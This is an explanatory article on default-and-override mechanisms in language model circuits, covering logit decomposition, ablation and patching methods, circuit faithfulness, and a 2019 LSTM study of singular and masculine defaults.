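# Default-and-override mechanisms in language model circuits

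## What it means for a model to have a default

A language model has a default-and-override mechanism when it makes one prediction unless something in the text causes it to make another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, have reported such mechanisms in tasks as different as choosing a pronoun and choosing a language.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the words "The princess lost", a small language model's top prediction for the next word is "her", with a probability of 0.586. The output alone does not show which of two explanations is right. The model may have had no leaning towards either pronoun until "princess" supplied one, or it may predict "his" by default for anyone who loses something, with "princess" overriding that default. The paper cautiously favours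 the second explanation, partly because the six small pieces of the network that are enough to produce "his" after "The prince lost" still produce "his" after "The princess lost" when they run on their own.

### How a model arrives at "her"

Language models process text as tokens, which are words and word fragments. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for "her" is 2 higher than the logit for "his", "her" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

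Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer carries a long list of numbers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. This list starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model learned for that token, and each layer adds its output to it. A later layer can cancel an earlier layer's output only by adding the negative of that output.

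Attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) both write to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head reads from the stream at some earlier tokens and writes an altered form of what it read into the stream at the current one. The model predicts the pronoun at the position of "lost", so "princess" can influence that prediction only through attention. An MLP works within a single position. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are its neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, which are scores, one per token. In the smallest GPT-2 model, this matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024).

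Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to one interpretable property, such as femaleness. They usually find these features with sparse dictionary methods, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

One can draw all this as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are their influence on one another. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers propose as the source of a given behaviour. Goodfire, the company where half of the paper's authors work, describes two routes for the princess sentence in its plain-language *Paper Summary*. One carries a femaleness signal forward from "princess", and the other detects the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns that could follow it. The second route would presumably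 raise the score of "his" as well as "her".

### The default as a term in a sum

Since the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, a logit is a sum as well. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives the exact form for a model without MLPs: take the embeddings, add the output of every head, and project the total onto the unembedding column for the token in question. The same holds for the difference between two logits, which suggests a simple way to write down what a default is:

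logit difference = logit("her") − logit("his") = b + c₁ + c₂ + …

Each c is the contribution of one cue, a part of the input that should decide between the two outputs. The term b is the logit difference that remains when no cue is present. The model has a default when b clearly favours one output, and that output is the default prediction. An override is a cue-driven computation whose contribution is large enough to reverse the sign of the sum. For example, suppose b is −2, so the model favours "his". If "princess" contributes +4, the logit difference becomes +2 and the model favours "her".

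Several things contribute to b. Elhage and colleagues point out that in attention-only models, any learned biases mostly end up as constant additions to the logits. The direct path from the current token's embedding to the unembedding also contributes. It skips every layer, so it can encode only what tends to follow that token, as "Obama" follows "Barack". In the princess example, the word "lost" contributes too. So b depends on both the model and the sentence frame, and "his" could be the default after one verb but not after another.

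The sum is an idealisation. MLPs are nonlinear, so the contribution of one cue can depend on the presence of another. Transformers also normalise the stream, rescaling it before each component reads it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats the additive picture as an approximation that leaves this step out. The omission can matter, as Stolfo and colleagues' study of certain final-layer neurons shows. These neurons write almost entirely into directions the unembedding ignores, so they barely change any logit directly. But they enlarge the stream, so the normalisation divides by a bigger number and the logits move closer together. The model becomes less confident, though its top token usually stays the same. Shrinkage that acts on every term alike cannot change the sign of the logit difference, but it does make the size of that difference a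 poor measure of how strong a default is.

The formula resembles Bayes' rule written in logarithms, where the log odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the prior log odds plus a term for the evidence. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed it up to 128 example answers from a persona it would not ordinarily adopt, such as a psychopathic one, and then asked it yes-or-no questions. In some runs they also added a vector to its activations to push it towards the persona. In their Bayesian model, the examples supply evidence and the added vector shifts the prior. The correlation between this model's predictions and Llama's probabilities on held-out data averaged 0.98 over five personas.

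That is a fit to behaviour, and it doesn't locate b in any particular component. As the examples accumulated, the probability of the persona's answer rose slowly, then steeply around one half, then levelled off. A gradual sum passed through a squashing function produces this curve, so an abrupt change from a model's default is not evidence of a switch inside it.

### Structures that resemble a default

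The main alternative to default and override is symmetric competition, in which each output needs its own cue and neither is favored when both cues are absent. The two mechanisms can look very similar, as another example with invented numbers shows.

| Structure | b | "princess" adds | "prince" adds | Result for "princess" | Result for "prince" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default and override | −2 | +4 | 0 | +2 ("her") | −2 ("his") |
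| Symmetric competition | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 ("her") | −2 ("his") |

The two structures give identical outputs. Adding a number to b and subtracting it from every cue's contribution never changes the prediction on a prompt that contains exactly one cue. Only a case with no cue separates the two structures, and clean cases are rare in natural language. "The pilot lost" has no explicitly gendered noun, but "pilot" may well push the model towards "his" by itself. Researchers therefore remove the cue inside the network, by ablation (deleting or replacing a component's contribution) or related methods.

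A gate selects which of two sources will supply the answer and carries no answer of its own. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found something like a gate in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model false statements, such as "The capital of France is London", each followed by a related question, and fine-tuned it to obey an instruction either to use the statement or to ignore it. They then searched the residual stream after layer 16 for a single direction that encoded which instruction the model had been given. With the instruction deleted from the prompt, they set the value along that direction themselves. A value of 6 should make the model answer "London", and −6 should make it answer "Paris". The model got both answers right for 83 per cent of the pairs of question and statement, compared with 95 per cent when the prompt included the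 instruction.

This is a gate because the same setting works for France, for Norway and for who makes the Mac Pro. A cue such as "princess" adds to the sum, pushing towards a particular word, whereas a gate multiplies. The direction that Minder and colleagues found does not specify a city, and the model seems to load the answer in later layers, after choosing the source.

The categories can overlap, though. A gate may have a setting it keeps unless some input changes it. If that setting is "use stored knowledge", the system as a whole has a default even though neither answer starts with an advantage over the other. Anyone who calls this a default should say whether they mean a default word or a default source.

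### Two ways to defeat a default

Overrides also differ in whether a cue lowers the logit of the default output or raises that of the alternative until it exceeds the default. Either can produce the same change in the logit difference, so reporting only that difference doesn't show which happened. The evidence is in the tokens other than the default and the alternative. Suppose that before any cue acts, "his" has a logit of 3, "her" 2 and "the" 1, and that these are the only candidates.

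| | P("his") | P("her") | P("the") |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Cue lowers "his" by 2 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Cue raises "her" by 2 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Suppression frees probability for every other token, "the" included. Promotion takes probability from all of them.

Promotion and suppression are both plausible in transformers. A head promotes a token by writing the token's direction into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons suppress information by reading it from the stream and writing back its negative, possibly only under certain conditions. The search procedure of Minder and colleagues includes a step that looks for late layers that push an answer back down after earlier layers have raised it. A suppressing component can also act earlier and keep the default pathway from writing anything.

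Linguists have long described grammar in similar terms. English forms plurals with *-s*, but "children" blocks "childs" because the general rule applies only where no more specific rule does. Paul Kiparsky named this principle the elsewhere condition, and the idea goes back to Pāṇini's ancient grammar of Sanskrit. Blocking in grammar is all or nothing, whereas a default in a neural network still contributes to the sum when it is outweighed. In the last row of the table, for example, "his" keeps a quarter of the probability.

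### Whether "default" means more than frequency

Any predictor that learns from text in which "his" is more common than "her" will lean towards "his" when it has no other evidence, and it would be a bad predictor if it didn't. On a deflationary view, b is just the prior that every statistical model has, and "default mechanism" is only a grander name for a table of frequencies.

Stolfo and colleagues identified neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons move the output towards or away from the overall distribution of tokens in the corpus, which the models default to when they are very uncertain. Elhage and colleagues observe that a transformer with no layers can at best reproduce how often one token follows another. Such a model has a default prediction after each token, and no earlier token can override it.

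The imbalance may come from language itself. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) studied a Dutch version of the language model BERT and found that context cues often failed to counteract the gender the model already associated with a word. It attributes this to Dutch grammar, and hence to the training text, because the unmarked form of a Dutch noun works in practice as a male default. The evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that test whether gender is linearly separable in the model's internal vectors. It therefore fits the deflationary view well, but the study does not examine the underlying circuit, if there is one.

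The deflationary view is probably right that most defaults come from frequencies in the training data, but it leaves open how a network implements them. A circuit claim adds that one identifiable pathway produces the default prediction and another overrides it. Frequency alone implies neither pathway, because a prior could be spread across all the weights, with no separable part that implements it.

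The stronger claim also has testable consequences that the weaker one lacks. If it is true, cutting the overriding path on the princess prompt should restore "his" as a definite prediction, whereas symmetric competition would leave the two pronouns roughly level. Damaging the default pathway should also weaken the prediction of "his" on prompts that contain no cue. Bushnaq and colleagues have evidence for the first effect in a 67-million-parameter model, but they stress that they have traced only a fraction of the computation behind the pronoun.

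## How ablation and counterfactual prompts test for a default

If "his" is a default, blocking the influence of "princess" on the prediction should make the model predict "his" again. No single connection in a transformer carries that influence, so a researcher has to pick two prompts to compare, find the part of the network that responds differently to them, and replace that part's output with another value. Each choice can affect whether a default appears.

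### From a pair of prompts to a subgraph

The test starts with a counterfactual pair, such as "The princess lost" and "The prince lost", which differ only in the cue. The choice of contrast determines which components the comparison reveals. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out the components that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with its Italian translation picks out those that deal with the language of the prompt. Components that behave the same way on both prompts don't show up.

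Comparing prince with princess is better at finding the override than the default, because whatever pushes towards "his" after both nouns makes no difference between the two runs. The wording of the prompts also matters. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that different counterfactual designs for the same task can lead to systematically different circuits, and that a circuit found on one sentence template doesn't always carry over to paraphrases.

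The next step is to measure the logit difference, defined from here on as the logit for "his" minus the logit for "her", so a positive score favours "his". Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most. Components that raise both logits equally do not affect it. Probabilities are harder to compare, because adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

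The logit difference can still be misleading, because a patch that simply damages the model tends to shrink any preference for "her", which looks like a shift towards "his". A masculine default should push the score above zero, so a rise from −1.5 to −0.2 after an ablation is weak evidence of one.

The third step is to find the subgraph. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automated a procedure that starts at the output and works backwards. The procedure replaces the value on one incoming edge with the value from the other prompt, runs the model, and measures how much the score changes. It keeps the edges that matter and repeats the test on the edges that feed into them. Faster methods estimate the effect of every edge from gradients, or train a mask that switches off as many edges as possible while preserving the behaviour.

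Most of these methods average over all the prompts in a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) objects that averaging assumes the model processes every example in the same way, and that the methods return a single circuit even if it doesn't. A search that pooled the prince and princess prompts could merge a default and its override into one graph. Searching each kind of prompt separately avoids this.

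### Cutting, keeping and swapping

With a subgraph for each prompt, a researcher can run three kinds of test.

In the first test, the researcher cuts the cue pathway by ablating the components that carry the signal from "princess" in the prompt "The princess lost". If "her" loses its lead, those components were necessary for that lead on that prompt. Symmetric competition also predicts this loss, so the result is evidence for a default only if "his" then takes a clear lead.

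The second test runs one prompt's subgraph on the other prompt. The researcher first finds a subgraph that produces "his" after "The prince lost" with everything else ablated, which shows that the subgraph is sufficient for that prompt. The researcher then runs the same subgraph on "The princess lost". If it still produces "his", it doesn't need a male noun to do so. Bushnaq and colleagues obtained this kind of result with six small pieces of their network.

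The third is activation patching in both directions. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves its activations, and copies some of them into a run on the other prompt. By convention, the prompt that shows the behaviour under study is "clean" and its counterfactual is "corrupted". Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests which are necessary to maintain it.

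Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. If a behaviour requires two components, noising either one breaks it, so noising finds both. Denoising only one doesn't restore the behaviour, because the other is still corrupted. If either component is enough by itself, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. A researcher who only tried noising could therefore wrongly conclude that a redundant override didn't exist. Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a damaged one, can also make a component look less important than it is.

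Sufficiency is also limited evidence of how a model produces a behaviour. A component late in the network receives the results of earlier computation, so copying its clean activation can restore the behaviour without showing how the model computed those results. In general, a successful denoising experiment identifies a cross-section of the circuit, and the rest may lie upstream.

### Two invented models

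Two hypothetical models show what these tests can distinguish. Model A has a default. Its score without any cue is b = +1.0, a male noun adds 0.5, and a female noun subtracts 2.5. In Model B, the cues compete symmetrically. Its b is 0, a male noun adds 1.5, and a female noun subtracts 1.5. Both models therefore score +1.5 after "The prince lost" and −1.5 after "The princess lost". If "his" and "her" are the only candidates, the chance of "his" is 82 per cent in the first case and 18 per cent in the second.

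Suppose also that separate components carry the male and female cues in each model, and that each contributes nothing when its noun is absent.

| Intervention | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Either prompt, both cue pathways cut | +1.0 | 0 |
| Princess prompt, both pathways copied from the prince run | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Princess prompt, only the female pathway copied from the prince run | +1.0 | 0 |
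| Princess prompt, only the male pathway copied from the prince run | −1.0 | 0 |
| Prince prompt, only the male pathway copied from the princess run | +1.0 | 0 |

Cutting the cues separates the models. Model A now gives "his" 73 per cent of the time and Model B 50 per cent.

Patching the whole gender signal doesn't distinguish the two models. It moves both from −1.5 to +1.5, because it replaces one cue with another and never leaves the model without one. Patching the two pathways one at a time does distinguish them. Model A stops producing "her" without the female pathway but still produces "his" without the male one, so only "her" depends on a cue. Model B doesn't show this asymmetry. This test only works if the pathways are separate. If a single attention head carries the signal for either gender, the researcher has to remove that signal or find a prompt with no gender cue.

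### When the ablation supplies the default

An ablation has to write something in place of the output it removes, because, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no null value for a component. The usual choices are these:

- Zero ablation writes zeros.
- Mean ablation writes the component's average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation writes its output on another prompt, drawn at random or chosen as a counterfactual.
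- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced, writes the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest on average to those of the intact model.

Now suppose a researcher mean-ablates the cue in Model B, using a dataset in which 75 per cent of the prompts have a male noun. The cue's average contribution is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × (−1.5) = +0.75, so Model B, which has no default, gives "his" 68 per cent of the time. The researcher could report a masculine default that came entirely from the dataset.

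A balanced dataset would remove this false default but also hide the real one. In Model A, the average contribution over equal numbers of male and female prompts is (0.5 − 2.5) / 2 = −1.0, which cancels b. In an additive model, replacing a cue by its mean gives the model's average score over the dataset. Since A and B have the same score on every prompt that contains a cue, mean ablation over such prompts can't distinguish them, whatever the ratio of male to female prompts.

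| What replaces the cue | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | +1.0 (73% "his") | 0 (50%) |
| Mean, 75% male prompts | +0.75 (68%) | +0.75 (68%) |
| Mean, 50% male prompts | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| Random resample, 75% male prompts | +1.5 or −1.5 (66% on average) | +1.5 or −1.5 (66% on average) |
| Optimal constant, 75% male prompts | +0.66 (66%) | +0.66 (66%) |
| Resample from a prompt with no cue | +1.0 (73%) | 0 (50%) |

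Zero ablation gives the right result for both models here only because the example defines a missing cue as a contribution of zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a real component. Suppose the head carrying gender in Model B writes +2.5 for a male noun and −0.5 for a female one, and a later layer always subtracts 1.0. The model's answers stay the same, but zeroing the head now leaves −1.0, so the model gives "his" only 27 per cent of the time and seems to have a feminine default.

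Resampling from a random prompt inserts a real cue, sometimes the wrong one, so the model always has gender information. The optimal constant has a different problem, which is that it gives the best guess possible without the noun, and that guess favours "his" if three prompts in four are about men. The figure in the table applies when the researcher measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

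Li and Janson designed their method for a different question, which is how well the model could have done without a component. They distinguish two ways an ablation does damage. Deletion removes information that later computation needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one or ends up in a state that did not occur in training. Among replacements that carry no information about the current prompt, the optimal constant does the least damage, so any extra damage from another such replacement comes from spoofing.

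They measured this in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage found by the older methods came from spoofing. A false default like Model B's is also spoofing, but it may not show up as damage, because leaning towards "his" improves the average guess on a mostly male dataset.

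Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the dataset and preserve whatever is constant. This is useful for keeping the sentence frame intact, but if a component writes a constant push towards "his" on every prompt, mean-ablating it leaves the push in place. A researcher who tried to remove the default pathway this way might wrongly conclude that it played no part.

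Similar effects occur in real models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied how models pick up labels from examples in the prompt. Its first mean baseline averaged over prompts with every pair of labels in the test set. Matching the baseline to the kind of label in each prompt reversed one result, and the isolated circuit's score on arbitrary symbols in a Qwen model fell from +0.49 to −0.28. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

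The choice of baseline seems to matter most for tests that keep a subgraph and ablate the rest, perhaps because they replace more of the network. In one model in *Through the Looking Glass*, the isolated circuit preserved 33 per cent of predictions when zeros replaced everything else, 5 per cent with means and 3 per cent with resampled values. The result of the corresponding necessity test varied by only seven points. Zero ablation gave the isolated circuit a higher score because it also removed components that had been suppressing the predicted token. An isolated "his" subgraph could look strong for the same reason, so this test needs more than one baseline.

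### How well a circuit matches the model

Researchers summarise how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour as its faithfulness. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, use a standard formula:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the intact network, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the intact network's logit difference, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated network.

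The circuit's score subtracts m(∅), so it excludes any lean towards "his" that remains when everything is ablated. A researcher studying defaults should report m(∅) as well as the ratio. Scores above 1 are also a problem, because a circuit that prefers "his" more strongly than the model does is missing something that suppresses "his". Arad and colleagues therefore use two summary measures over circuits of different sizes. One rewards high faithfulness, and the other penalises any distance from 1. The second is the better guide to the whole mechanism, including the parts that work against the answer.

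A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the ablation is done. "Interpretability in the Wild" reported that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the evaluation with small changes, such as ablating edges instead of whole components, or replacing activations with resampled values instead of averages. Some versions gave scores above 100 per cent and others gave scores below zero. Even with one method, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, where scores varied widely and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent.

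Miller and colleagues also examined tiny transformers compiled from a known program, where the correct circuit should be clear. One edge carried only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroyed that information and so placed the edge in the circuit, while resampling excluded the edge because positions are the same in every prompt and the information survived. They concluded that defining a circuit requires specifying the ablation method as well as the set of prompts. Similarly, defining a default as what the model predicts without the cue seems to require specifying what replaces the cue.

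### Several circuits for one behaviour

Finding a faithful circuit doesn't rule out others. In Model A, either of two separate subgraphs is enough to produce "his" after "The prince lost": the default pathway, which scores +1.0 alone, or the male cue, which scores +0.5 alone. On the princess prompt, the default pathway still gives "his", while the male cue gives a tie. A search that found only the male cue would miss the default.

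In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternatives in GPT-2. They trained a mask to select a small set of edges that could perform a task with every other edge set to zero. They then repeated the search, penalising reuse of edges from the first set. On IOI this gave subgraphs of 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of roughly 32,500. Both ranked the correct name above the wrong one on every prompt, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the edges found in either. Overlaps on the other tasks ranged from 5.1 to 11.0 per cent. One of these tasks, gender agreement between a noun and a word such as "herself", is close to the princess example. Its two subgraphs scored 96.0 and 95.3 per cent and overlapped by 6.2 per cent.

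Across 20 runs on IOI with the penalty, the subgraphs averaged about 930 edges but shared only 11. The team also found three edges that reached 86.7 per cent accuracy by themselves. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two cut it to between 31 and 32 per cent. Testing each edge separately would have wrongly suggested that none of them mattered.

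Removing the first IOI subgraph from the model left accuracy at 46.2 per cent, about the level of guessing, although most of the second subgraph's edges were still there. The two are therefore not simply spare copies of each other, and a subgraph's performance in isolation may be a poor guide to its role in the whole network. The searches also optimised performance on a choice between two answers, which many combinations of edges might achieve. When Chen and colleagues used another method and required circuits to match the model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary, the least similar pair on IOI overlapped by 34 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent under the narrower objective. Requiring a closer match to the model seems to reduce the number of possible circuits but still leave more than one.

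Different circuit graphs might also implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits with different structures were functionally interchangeable. Circuits taken from one band of a task's inputs had a small advantage on that band when the test used resampling. The advantage vanished under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation, so the paper attributes it to the resampled values rather than to specialisation.

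Uniqueness may also depend on how confident the model is. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* took groups of neurons that a typical study would report, in language models from three families, and tested every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Models are often least confident on prompts without a cue, so a claim to have found *the* default circuit needs particular care. The claim that a default exists is safer, because if cutting the cue pathway brings back "his" under several baselines, the number of subgraphs that could have produced it matters little.

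### Right answers and wrong ones

A circuit can reproduce a model's correct answers without explaining its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by separating the prompts a model answered correctly from those it got wrong. For each group, the paper measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, including the same wrong answer.

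GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts. The team tested the original hand-built circuit and three that automated methods had found. Under mean ablation, these circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of its correct answers but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its errors. The hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2 per cent of the errors. Because GPT-2 small is right on more than 99 per cent of these prompts, failing to reproduce its errors barely changes an average over all of them.

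Part of the gap between agreement on correct answers and agreement on errors arises because models tend to make errors by narrow margins, so any small disturbance can change the answer. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B matched 80.0 per cent of the model's correct answers and 54.9 per cent of its errors. When Zhang and colleagues counted only correct answers that the model had chosen by equally narrow margins, agreement fell to 46.7 per cent, below the figure for errors. On IOI, however, a gap remained in every configuration after the same adjustment. Some circuits don't match errors less often than correct answers. One circuit for completing Python documentation matched 69.4 per cent of errors and 65.6 per cent of correct answers.

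The team then tried to repair the hand-built IOI circuit by restoring attention heads it had left out, each at a specified position in the sentence. On a fresh set of 26,000 prompts with 225 errors, 63 such additions raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3 per cent of the errors, and biasing the circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4 per cent.

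Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence, such as "bone", which should have been irrelevant. When the team replaced the object with "snack" only in the information that the restored heads read from that position, the correct name returned in 107 of 137 cases. The hand-built circuit couldn't explain those errors because it had left out the object's influence.

Errors should be especially informative about defaults, because a default should reappear when an override fails. Suppose Models A and B occasionally fail to detect the noun. Model A then outputs "his" too often for princesses but rarely errs for princes, whereas Model B performs at chance for both. A circuit that explains only correct answers can't be tested against this prediction.

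### What a convincing demonstration needs

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats strong evidence for a circuit as a pattern of results. Patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples. For a default, the main requirements are:

- **Both directions.** Cut the cue pathway for each gender and patch activations both ways. The override should be necessary for "her", while "his" should survive without a male cue. Patching unrelated components should have no such effect.
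- **A neutral prompt.** Use several sentences without a gendered noun and check that they give the same default as the ablation. Several are necessary because a word like "pilot" may carry a cue of its own.
- **More than one ablation baseline.** Include values from neutral prompts, and state the mix of prompts behind any average. Adversarial masking, which ablates the supposedly unimportant parts in the most damaging combination, is a stricter check on an isolated subgraph.
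- **Many prompts.** Include paraphrases, prompts that played no part in finding the circuit and prompts that the model gets wrong, and report the spread of results along with the average.

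## Singular and masculine defaults in a 2019 recurrent network

The claim that a language model makes one prediction by default is older than transformer circuit analysis. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, argued that a recurrent network predicts singular verbs and masculine pronouns by default, and plural or feminine ones only when the text supplies enough evidence.

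They studied a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design that was common before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries two lists of numbers forward: a cell state, which serves as memory, and a hidden state, from which it predicts the next word. At each word it computes a candidate update to the memory and three gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

new cell state = forget gate × old cell state + input gate × candidate

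new hidden state = output gate × tanh(new cell state)

The candidate and the gates each depend on the current word, the previous hidden state and a bias term, which is a learned constant. Jumelet and colleagues call these constants intercepts, to distinguish them from other kinds of bias. A final matrix, the decoder, turns the hidden state into logits and adds an intercept for each word in the vocabulary. Intercepts don't vary with the text, so they are an obvious place to look for a default.

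### Dividing a prediction among its sources

The paper uses Generalised Contextual Decomposition, which extends a technique Murdoch and colleagues published in 2018. The researcher picks a phrase, such as "The boys", and expresses every state in the network as a sum of two parts, one caused by the phrase and the other by everything else.

Nonlinear functions don't split this way by themselves. Suppose tanh receives 2 from a word and 1 from an intercept, so its output is tanh(3), or about 0.995. If the intercept is added first, it contributes 0.76 and the word contributes 0.23. If the word is added first, it contributes 0.96 and the intercept 0.03. The method averages over every order, which gives the word 0.60 and the intercept 0.40. This average is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory.

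Multiplying the divided gates by the divided states produces 15 terms at each step, and the researcher chooses which of them to credit to the phrase. For example, a sentence's subject determines the form of the verb, but later words determine when the model needs that form. Murdoch and colleagues discarded terms in which later words gate information from the phrase, while Jumelet and colleagues credited those terms to the phrase.

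Other choices isolate the intercepts. One is to count no word as part of the phrase, so only the intercepts and the network's starting state contribute. Another is to include the subject's contribution but leave out all its interactions with the intercepts. In each case, the method computes logits from the selected part alone and checks which verb form scores higher.

### Singular verbs without a singular cue

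The network, which Gulordava and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, has two layers of 650 units. The test sentences come from *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019). In the main set, a distracting noun separates the subject from the verb, as in "The boys near the car greet".

Jumelet and colleagues first calculated how much each earlier word contributed to a verb's logit. The subject contributed the most to a plural verb's logit. It contributed relatively little to a singular verb's logit, which received strong contributions from words with no grammatical number. The next table gives the percentage of sentences in which each part of the computation favoured the correct verb.

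| Subject, distractor | Full model | Subject only | Intercepts only | Subject without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The intercepts favoured the singular verb in almost all cases, whether or not it was correct. Plural subjects were enough to produce plural verbs with or without the intercepts, but the network was less accurate on singular subjects without them.

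The paper describes the last column as a strong preference for plural verbs, which seems overstated. The singular form still scored higher after most singular subjects, even though these figures include the decoder's intercept, which on average favours plural verbs. Removing that intercept as well raises the two singular figures to 88.7 and 83.5 per cent. A singular noun therefore seems to add some evidence of its own for the singular form, much as the male noun in Model A slightly reinforced an existing default.

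How much a singular noun adds depends on a detail of the method. The team originally followed Murdoch and colleagues in always placing the intercept first when dividing up a nonlinear function. They realised how much this mattered only after peer review, and the paper includes both sets of results. With the intercept first, the intercepts-only column hardly changes, but the singular figures in the last column fall to 14.8 and 14.3 per cent. The intercepts therefore bias the model towards the singular in both sets of results, but the contribution of a singular noun could be substantial or close to nothing.

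Word frequency doesn't obviously explain this default, because the plural forms of the test verbs occurred more than five times as often in the training text as the singular forms. But English plural verbs look the same as infinitives and several other forms. This is one reason Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) used Italian for a follow-up study in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. The relevant frequency is how often each form follows a noun subject, but a raw count of "greet" also includes its uses after "to", "will" and "they". The decoder's intercept may reflect the raw count, while the intercepts inside the network may reflect something closer to the frequency after noun subjects.

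### Masculine pronouns and job titles

Jumelet and colleagues tested gender with sentences such as "The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him". Either pronoun could follow "because", so the model's choice can't be scored as right or wrong. They built 500 sentences for each combination of male and female subject and object. One version used unambiguous nouns such as "king" and "bride", and the other used job titles with a stereotyped gender, such as "doctor" and "nurse". The table shows how often the full model favoured "he" over "she".

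| Subject, object | Unambiguous nouns | Job titles |
|---|---|---|
| Male, male | 100% | 100% |
| Male, female | 58.6% | 94.6% |
| Female, male | 37.0% | 88.8% |
| Female, female | 1.2% | 84.6% |

The intercepts by themselves favoured "he" in every sentence of both versions. Part of this comes from the decoder, whose intercept is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". That difference of 1.66 alone would make "he" about 5.3 times as probable as "she". Without the decoder's intercepts, those inside the network still favoured "he" in 84.8 to 98.0 per cent of sentences, depending on the condition.

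Unambiguous female nouns strongly counteracted this default. In sentences with two such nouns, the subject's contribution favoured "she" 99.2 per cent of the time. Adding the decoder's intercept to that contribution alone shifted the preference to "he" in 77.2 per cent of cases. The full model still almost always chose "she", so overriding the default apparently required more than the subject's contribution.

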